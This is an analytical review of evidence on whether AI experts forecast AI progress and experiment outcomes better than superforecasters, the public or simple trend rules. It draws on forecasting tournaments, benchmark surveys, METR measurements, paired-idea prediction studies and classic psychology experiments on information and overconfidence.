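The experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed, or they may simply have been more optimistic about AI in a period when progress beat almost everyone's expectations. Both explanations fit the table above, because all four outcomes were surprisingly high and the group with the higher forecasts would have done better whatever its reasons. The four outcomes are also closer to one piece of evidence than to four, since general improvements in language models drove them all.

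The experts' odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters' on every question, and both groups thought the QuALITY outcome the most likely and the Olympiad gold the least likely. This is weak evidence that the experts shared the superforecasters' opinions but were more optimistic by a roughly fixed amount. Detailed technical knowledge would more naturally raise some forecasts a lot and leave others unchanged. But with only four questions, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The extra optimism could also come from knowing that language models were improving steadily with scale, which would be real knowledge about a coarse feature.

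The climate questions provide a better test because the technologies fell short of forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but this time that made them less accurate. These experts were not the AI specialists, so the result doesn't show that the AI specialists were too optimistic. But it suggests that specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies in their field, which would make their forecasts more accurate when a technology exceeds expectations.

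A third explanation is that the AI experts had more recent news. In mid-2022, Google's model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7 per cent to 50 per cent. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that the score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, while the experts' first forecasts were much higher. The superforecasters seem to have missed Minerva, and they raised their forecasts once they learned of it. Knowing the latest score is useful, but it requires no understanding of how Minerva works.

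The groups' forecasts about AI development support the same conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with trend estimates from Epoch AI. The experts, who in this comparison include specialists in other risks, estimated that the most expensive training run at the time cost $60 million, which matched Epoch AI's figure, while the superforecasters estimated $35 million. But the experts expected spending to grow by only 6 to 20 per cent a year, hardly more than the superforecasters' 6 to 11 per cent and far below Epoch AI's 34 to 91 per cent. Their accurate estimate of current spending did not lead them to expect the trend to continue.

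The experts' initial forecasts of the cost of training were far higher than the superforecasters'. After the discussions, the experts lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. If the experts' first forecasts were better, the tournament's final figures understate what the experts knew.

The Institute also scored two simple algorithms, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate on the AI benchmarks, so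 the overall result doesn't show that an algorithm would have beaten the AI experts on questions about AI.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent. Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with a probability distribution for each score.

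In June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4 per cent, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where the result was far outside their distribution, although they had a month more information than Steinhardt. He ranked the tournament's AI experts below himself and Metaculus but above its superforecasters. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to judge both groups partly by newer Metaculus forecasts. The Institute's later results also placed the experts above the superforecasters.

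These results don't clearly show that AI researchers learn faster than superforecasters, though they are sometimes taken to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. But Steinhardt's impression that the experts did poorly in the first year came only from informal conversations. In the second year, he compared formal forecasts for which the forecasters could win money. He thought the extra effort explained part of the change, and that experts who choose to register forecasts might be better than those who don't.

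Steinhardt's own forecasts also show the difference between technical knowledge and practice at forecasting. His median forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 80.7 per cent, and the tournament experts' was 80 per cent. But he gave a 5 per cent chance of a score above 97.5 per cent, while the experts gave the same chance of a score above 95 per cent. A year later, Metaculus put the chance of exceeding 97.5 per cent at 7 per cent and the chance of exceeding 95 per cent at 15 per cent, so the experts seem to have been overconfident. Steinhardt attributed the difference to having practised calibration more, which a person can do without knowing anything about AI.

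Steinhardt had also written down his technical reasons. He listed several possible improvements on MATH, such as training on more mathematical text and getting models to reason in steps, and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. He later judged that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data. One improvement he expected did happen, but it used data that the rules did not allow. His forecast also drew on the overall trend, so we can't tell from its accuracy how much the technical analysis contributed, and with only two resolved questions it would be hard to tell anyway.

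### Forecasts for the end of 2025

By 2025 some forecasters had stopped underestimating benchmark progress. The website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 421 respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and 73 per cent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

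| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

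Two of the starting scores have a second, later figure because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 after the survey opened. On the four benchmarks measured in percentages, the median forecasts were off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30 points, even using the later starting scores. The median forecasts therefore easily beat the no-change algorithm, which individual forecasters in the tournament had failed to beat.

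It is less clear that they beat a trend line. Their worst forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because people reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extrapolating past scores. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had multiplied the survey's starting figure by two or three, a typical growth rate. A trend line would also have been too low, since tripling even a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

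Respondents did no better than chance at forecasting whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 per cent probability that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. So a sample with a lot of AI experience forecast benchmark scores quite well but other consequences of AI much less well, perhaps because there were fewer past data to extrapolate.

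The survey bears on whether optimism about AI improves forecasts, though it did not compare experts with outsiders. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but the second group was slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Optimism therefore did not help people predict 2025 in the way it could have helped them predict 2022 to 2025.

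### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The broadest current comparison is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. It includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are a mix of highly cited computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of the panel's questions have no answers yet, so it mainly shows whether the groups disagree.

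Experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and where they differ, experts usually expect more progress. The public expects less progress than either group. For example, the median expert predicted a score of 75 per cent on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50 per cent.

Differences among experts are better evidence of the effect of technical knowledge, because computer scientists presumably know far more than economists about how AI systems work. Yet Murphy and colleagues found that these differences were small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 reached the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about 20 would do so by chance alone. If technical knowledge changes forecasts on these questions, it doesn't consistently raise or lower those of computer scientists as a group. It could still make individual computer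 scientists more accurate, since upward and downward changes to their forecasts would cancel out in the median.

The panel's most informative recent question is about a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The model's *80 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which this chance is 80 per cent. A model with a three-hour horizon usually succeeds at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

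*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two medians.

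Extrapolating the trend gives higher numbers than the experts' median. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published just before the survey, reported that two of the project's forecasters had lowered their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. If the 80 per cent horizon grows at the same rate from 1.5 hours on 20 April, it will reach 6.4 hours by the end of December with a doubling time of 4 months, 5.5 hours with 4.5 months, and 4.3 hours with the older estimate of 5.5 months. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about 7 months.

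| Source of forecast | 80 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 5.5 months | 4.3 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 4.5 months | 5.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours |

The question stays open until the end of 2026, so we don't yet know whether the trend will prove more accurate than the forecasts. There is also a sensible reason to forecast below the trend. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures only some models, and sometimes only long after their release, so the highest published result may be lower than the highest horizon any model has. A forecaster who knew this might lower her number, but it seems unlikely that all three groups made the same adjustment.

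The panel also predicted when a model would first reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours. The median year was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At the two faster doubling times, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in early 2027. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile, because they expected the horizon to more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then take three or four years to grow from 3.4 hours to eight. They may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have stayed close to the displayed figure for the first question and relied on a general feeling about AI for the second.

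On the eight-hour question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the opposite of 2022. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimates of AI's eventual effect on society about twice as much as the experts did. If the eight-hour horizon arrives early, the superforecasters will score better, but that would be weak evidence that technical knowledge is a handicap, just as the experts' lead on MATH is weak evidence that it helps.

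One of the panel's earlier forecasts has already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and three between them, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest, and the 2026 forecast was too low by only three problems.

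Working closely with the measurements does not prevent this kind of error. A forecaster who had joined METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI progress, that her predictions for software engineering in 2026 felt "much too conservative" a month after she made them.

### Why comparing groups cannot settle the question

Experts and superforecasters differ in forecasting skill as well as technical knowledge, so their near-tie in the tournament doesn't show whether technical knowledge helps. If technical knowledge and forecasting skill each improved a person's average Brier score by 0.03, experts with only the knowledge would tie with superforecasters with only the skill. The two groups would also tie if neither knowledge nor skill improved scores at all.

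The difference in forecasting skill is certainly large. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The Institute chose its experts for their prominence, and prominent researchers may never have scored a forecast. A researcher with an excellent understanding of AI could lose to a superforecaster just by making her distributions too narrow, as the tournament's AI experts probably did on MATH.

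The superforecasters also seem to have worked harder on each question than the experts. When panel members explained their forecasts, 47 per cent of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25 per cent of the experts', although length is a crude measure of effort. The public's poor results could likewise reflect less knowledge of AI, less practice at forecasting or less time spent.

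The groups also differ in background. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about powerful AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. If this experience led the experts to expect fast progress, they would have done better on the AI questions without using any technical knowledge. Many people counted as experts also don't build AI systems, and more than half of the panel's experts are economists or policy specialists.

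Some experts also have secret information. One tournament participant later said that he skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before it was public. A less scrupulous participant who knew the score could have made an almost perfect forecast that would have been mistaken for expertise.

Agreement between groups is as ambiguous as a difference in accuracy. Everyone on the panel could know that the best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If most people roughly double the current figure, experts, superforecasters and the public will all forecast about 3 hours, whatever they know about AI. A displayed figure can influence a whole sample even when it is wrong. When the panel forecast how much of American working time would involve generative AI in 2030, respondents saw a starting figure of 2 per cent, and the median expert answered 18. A later version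 of the source put the starting figure at about 4 per cent, so the median expert's forecast was nine times the figure shown but only about four times the better estimate.

Researchers could adjust statistically for some of these differences, for example by comparing experts and superforecasters who have similar track records and spent the same time on each question. But the two groups would probably still differ in how optimistic they were and what news they had seen.

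Most of these exercises also ask about the best score any AI system will reach on a known benchmark, where technical detail can help least. An expert who could reliably tell which of two training methods works better would have almost no chance to show it on such questions, but could show it on questions about particular experiments.

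## Can experts predict the results of particular AI experiments?

Researchers usually compare training methods on models of about the same size, so the type of system and its scale are little help in predicting which method will do better. If AI experts predict such results better than chance, they probably have technical knowledge they can use in forecasts.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produces language models. The researchers read descriptions of two ideas and predicted which had done better in experiments. On 45 pairs, their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as chance.

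### Building the pairs

Wen and colleagues took the ideas and results from papers at leading AI conferences. Each pair consists of two methods that researchers had tested on at least three shared benchmarks. For example, the methods might be two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to do things its developer tried to prevent), and the benchmarks would measure how often each one succeeds. Wen and colleagues counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one and dropped ties.

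They paired methods only if the results came from the same paper, because results from different papers can differ for irrelevant reasons, such as data preparation. A language model wrote the descriptions and was told to leave out any results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the model based its description of a rival on the paper that introduced it. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the papers, and in the last of four rounds of cross-checking they found mistakes in 2.5 per cent of the pairs they sampled.

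This produced 6,000 pairs for training a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 1,585 for testing it. At least one idea in each test pair was published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the model could not have memorized the result.

The 45 pairs for the human experts covered five topics: long texts, alignment (getting models to behave as intended), reasoning, agents and efficiency. Five experts judged each topic. About two-thirds of them had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely on it. They chose an idea from each pair and wrote a reason, averaging nine minutes per pair.

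### How much skill could the experts have had?

The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 34 to 64 per cent. If five people are each right 55 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 59 per cent of the time, which is inside the interval. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time, which is outside it. The result is therefore evidence against a large ability to predict these outcomes, though the experts may have a small one.

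Wen and colleagues also took the best expert on each topic and found that these five people together were right on 60.0 per cent of the pairs (27 of 45). But they picked the best experts by their scores on the same pairs, so luck inflates this figure. If all 25 experts had tossed coins, the best one on each topic would together have got about 31 pairs right, so the 60 per cent is no sign of skill. It doesn't mean the experts were worse than chance either, because real experts share opinions, which makes the best of them stand out less than the best coin tosser would.

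The experts did, however, agree with each other more often than if they had answered at random. On average, they sided with the majority on their topic 75.1 per cent of the time. People answering by coin toss in groups of five would do so 69 per cent of the time, because a majority always includes at least three of the five. Over 45 pairs, a difference this large is unlikely to be a coincidence. The experts seem to have shared some opinions about what makes an idea work, but those opinions did not make their predictions noticeably more accurate.

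The experts may have shared a preference for mathematical complexity. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, and they report that the experts often chose it anyway. This is limited evidence that the preference made the experts less accurate overall, because it would have helped them on pairs where the more complex idea won. The preference reduces overall accuracy only if complex ideas win less often than the experts think.

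The experts might also have done better under other conditions. They had to write a reason for every prediction, and no second group made predictions without giving reasons, so we can't tell whether this changed their answers. They received $50 for completing their pairs, whether or not they were right. The pairs may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset in one place but elsewhere describe them only as a sample from five popular topics.

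Another limitation is that every idea in the test came from a published paper. Researchers seldom publish ideas that fail completely, so the test contains few such ideas, which experienced researchers might be best at recognising. An expert who can reject the worst tenth of a laboratory's proposals is useful, but that skill would add little to their score on this test.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* avoids this selection. In the study, 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model, and spent over 100 hours on each. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Comparing their scores with earlier reviews of the same ideas is close to checking a prediction against its outcome, but the later score is a reviewer's opinion rather than a measured result.

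Predictions of experiments are also poor outside AI. In *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 tasks from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry, human experts predicted the outcomes with about 20 per cent accuracy and language models with 14 to 26 per cent. Those percentages can't be compared with 48.9 per cent, because the tasks differ.

### Evidence from a trained language model

A language model's performance on the same task suggests that these results can be predicted from a description, even though the experts failed to do so. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a program that finds and summarises relevant older papers. It scored 77.0 per cent on the full test set, so the descriptions and the older papers together contain a good deal of information about which idea will win.

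On the experts' 45 pairs, the model got 29 right (64.4 per cent), a small lead over the experts' 22. If the model and the experts made unrelated mistakes, we would expect them to disagree on about 23 pairs, with the model right on about 15 and the experts on about 8. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The model was also trained on thousands of pairs with known outcomes, while the experts had no comparable practice, so its lead may come more from feedback than from knowledge of AI.

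Wen and colleagues tried several versions of the model. The first three rows of the table are for 600 of the test pairs.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no older papers | 42.0% |
| Untrained, abstracts of older papers | 38.8% |
| Untrained, summaries of whole older papers | 53.0% |
| Untrained, baseline for the versions below | 51.4% |
| Trained on outcomes | 77.0% |
| Trained on written reasoning, chosen at random | 48.0% |
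| Trained on written reasoning, chosen by a language model | 47.8% |

Some scores are below 50 per cent because of how Wen and colleagues marked the answers. They showed the model every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted its answer as wrong if its choice changed. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25 per cent on average, and a model that always picks the first idea scores zero. A model that answers consistently on 80 per cent of the pairs, and is right on 65 per cent of those, scores 52 per cent, so a score near 50 per cent can reflect real skill. Wen and colleagues describe several untrained models with scores around 50 per cent as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. The rule also makes their comparison with the experts somewhat unfair to the model, because the experts did not have to answer twice.

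The same rule makes the improvement from reading whole papers harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues attribute the improvement to details that abstracts leave out, such as comparisons with particular rival methods, and found that abstracts made the model favour older ideas. But whole papers could also have made the model's answers more consistent, which would raise its score even if it was no better at recognising good ideas.

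The difference between training on outcomes and training on reasoning is larger, but this is probably due to how Wen and colleagues got their examples of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 explain its predictions and kept the explanations that led to the right answer. A model with little skill will often reach the right answer by luck, so many of these explanations were probably bad, as Wen and colleagues also suspect. The result doesn't show that sound reasoning would be useless for training, and it isn't evidence about whether human experts predict better without giving reasons.

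The trained model may also have learned something other than which ideas are technically better. A paper's own method usually beats the methods it is compared with, so a model could do well by identifying that method, perhaps by picking the newer idea. But the trained model was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, which is evidence against this shortcut. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it favour them either. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker model, rose only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent with the same training, so any shortcut must be hard to learn.

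Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest other features that the trained model might favour, such as a narrow focus on one task, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3 per cent when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5 per cent when it didn't. The trained model may therefore rely on some of these features, but it does much better than chance even when they favour the losing idea. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other misleading clues.

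They also tested the model on unpublished ideas, each paired with the standard method it was meant to improve on. The model was right on 63.6 per cent of 33 pairs, but the confidence interval runs from about 45 to 80 per cent, so this could be luck. A model could also reach such a score by always giving the same answer, if most of the new ideas failed or most succeeded.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, with the same number of experts and the same scores in its abstract. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), uses a larger set of 11,488 pairs but studies only language models. The estimate of human accuracy therefore still depends on the original 45 pairs.

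### Designing experiments without predicting them

Researchers run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next; they rarely have to choose between two ideas after nine minutes of reading. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) studied this iterative work with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The experts worked on eight problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, with at least two experts on each. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. Then they described experiments in words, and an AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each expert tried to get the best score on the problem using one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

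Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models the same problems and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. The best expert attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the most successful model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

A person can do well at this without being good at prediction. A researcher who is unsure which of three data filters will work best can try all three on a small sample and keep the winner, even if she expected it to come last. She does need to design a fair comparison, stop when an experiment is going badly and avoid mistaking luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest experts were good at telling luck from progress. These experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller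 than that. Another model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Good predictions would still save a researcher computing time by letting her skip experiments whose results she could predict, but one can't tell from the final score how much she relied on them.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, but only for AI models. They used 1,173 experiments that experts and models had proposed on four of the problems. For each experiment, they gave the predicting model the problem, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments from the same attempt, then had it predict the new experiment's score.

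They measured errors as multiples of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting that it would equal the best so far gave 0.56. The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and the smallest error that Jaffe and Sherburn think possible, so their average error is about 0.41.

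The models therefore clearly outperformed both simple rules. They may have based their predictions on the content of the proposed experiments, or on patterns in the earlier scores that the simple rules miss. Telling these apart would require a comparison in which some models are not given the new experiment's description. The 24 experts made no scored predictions, so TasteVal also does not show whether people who design good experiments can predict their results.

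### Luck in training runs

TasteVal's estimate of the smallest possible error may be its most useful figure for judging human experts. A model's starting parameters and the order of its training data are usually random, so two runs of the same method can end with different scores. Experts can't predict that difference, however much technical knowledge they have.

To estimate the smallest error a forecaster could achieve, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random starting points. A forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.21, about a third of the error from predicting the last score again. The real minimum is higher, because the AI agent can also implement the same description in slightly different ways, and the repeated runs did not include this variation. However, a forecaster who knew about such choices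 in advance could predict part of their effect.

Chance also limits how accurately anyone could predict the results of the pairs in the study by Wen and colleagues. Suppose one method is truly better than another by one standard deviation of the scores from identical runs. If researchers run each method once, the better one scores higher 76 per cent of the time, so someone who always knew which method was better would still be wrong on 24 per cent of such pairs. Using several benchmarks reduces the problem, but not by much if they all test the same trained model, because a lucky run may raise all the scores together.

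Nobody seems to have measured how large the differences in those 45 pairs were compared with this kind of noise. If most of the differences were small, even excellent experts would have scored well below 100 per cent. But noise cannot easily explain a score of 48.9 per cent, given that a model reached 77.0 per cent on the full set. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that could be scored with little noise, so luck may account for more of the error in other AI experiments.

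### Forecasts of a trial of AI coding tools

AI experts also made scored forecasts of a single, much larger experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools on each task, and compared how long the two sets of tasks took.

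Before the result was known, 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economics experts read detailed information about the study, including its design, the projects and how many of the programmers had used AI tools before. They then forecast how AI would change the time the tasks took, for a payment of up to $50 or $100 depending on accuracy. On average, the machine-learning experts predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 38 per cent, and the economists predicted 39 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

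The machine-learning experts presumably knew much more than the economists about how the tools worked, but the two groups' average forecasts were almost the same. Both groups may have relied on earlier studies, two of which had found speedups of 21 and 56 per cent on simpler, artificial coding tasks. Becker and colleagues think the slowdown came partly from the programmers' familiarity with their projects and from those projects' size and complexity. A machine-learning expert may be no better than an economist at judging the effects of such details of the setting.

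This is still only one outcome, and all 88 experts could have been wrong about it for the same reason, so their forecasts are not 88 independent tests of expertise. In addition, the trial measured how people work with AI rather than how well an AI system performs.

The programmers themselves could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong to expect AI to make them faster. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times when AI was forbidden and 0.64 when it was allowed. They expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

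METR, where Becker and colleagues carried out the trial, later reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025 and used newer tools (METR 2026). Ten of the original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For 47 new programmers, the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers these estimates unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

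The experts were still wrong about the tools of early 2025, but the later results suggest another possible explanation for their mistake. An expert might have understood that AI tools would soon save time, but expected it a year too early. A single trial can't distinguish that expert from one who had no idea how useful the tools would become.

The second experiment also hints that programmers can predict where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates that AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving. The programmers made those predictions before they knew whether they could use AI on the task, so the difference could reflect knowledge of their own work. But this comparison, too, omits the tasks they held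 back, which were often the ones where they expected AI to save the most time.

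## Does adding technical detail make predictions more accurate?

The experts who forecast the result of METR's coding trial all read detailed information about it, so we can't tell from their forecasts whether they would have been as accurate with a two-line summary. Testing this would require an information ablation, which compares the accuracy of forecasters given different amounts of information. Nobody appears to have done this with AI experts, but psychologists have done it with gamblers, clinicians and sports fans, and computer scientists have recently started doing it with language models.

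### Horse races and a case history

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to investment researchers, Slovic described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers, people who estimate how well each horse will do. From a list of 88 variables in the horses' past-performance charts, each handicapper picked the five he would most like to have, then the best 10, 20 and 40. He then predicted the first five places in 40 past races, without knowing which horses they were. He predicted each race four times, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, and stated his confidence each time.

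On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40, according to the part of the talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020). With more information, three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. With five variables, they picked the winner 17 per cent of the time and expected to do so 19 per cent of the time, according to *Additional information*, a chapter of online notes on decision-making. They were therefore almost perfectly calibrated at first, and became overconfident as they received more information.

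The handicappers also became less consistent with more variables, changing their rankings more when they judged the same race a second time. In the lens model, inconsistency lowers accuracy, so it may have cancelled out the benefit of useful information in the extra variables.

The handicappers chose their best five variables first, so the study shows only that adding the sixth to fortieth best did not improve accuracy on average. The differences between individuals may also be luck. A handicapper who picks 17 per cent of winners gets about seven out of 40 races right, so one or two races could make him look better or worse.

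In 1965 Stuart Oskamp found a similar pattern among 32 people: eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. They read a case history of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran, in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20 per cent right.

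| After reading | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1: brief introduction | 26% | 33% |
| Part 2: childhood | 23% | 39% |
| Part 3: school and college | 28% | 46% |
| Part 4: army service and later life | 28% | 53% |

Oskamp's study covers only one patient, and perhaps nobody could have answered the questions well from that case history. In both studies, each participant answered the same questions repeatedly, so they already had an answer in mind when they received new information. *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) describes earlier research in which a first tentative answer biased how people searched for new information and interpreted ambiguous evidence. Someone who saw all 40 variables at once might have used them better.

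### When extra information helps

Later experiments dealt with some of these problems. Hall, Ariss and Todorov, in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. All participants saw each team's win record and the half-time score, and half also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate. Fans who saw the names relied less on the statistics and tended to favour familiar teams. The study compared different people, so it didn't depend on anyone revising an earlier answer.

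*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. In one of them, experts on college football predicted games without knowing which teams were playing, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the mental limits that keep them from using extra information well.

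More information does sometimes improve accuracy. In a 1986 experiment, people estimated a set of similar quantities and gave a range for each one. With more information, their estimates became more accurate and their ranges wider, so they were less overconfident. This may be because the quantities were alike, which makes it easier to learn what each piece of information means. The people who answered questions about Joseph Kidd got no such practice, because they never learned whether an answer was right.

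Even a formula doesn't always predict better with more information. Gigerenzer and colleagues (1999) found that a rule using one good cue could predict homelessness and school drop-out rates better than a regression on many cues. The regression improved when it used the exact values of the cues instead of reducing each to yes or no. Whether an extra cue helps depends on how precisely it can be measured and whether there are enough past cases to learn its weight.

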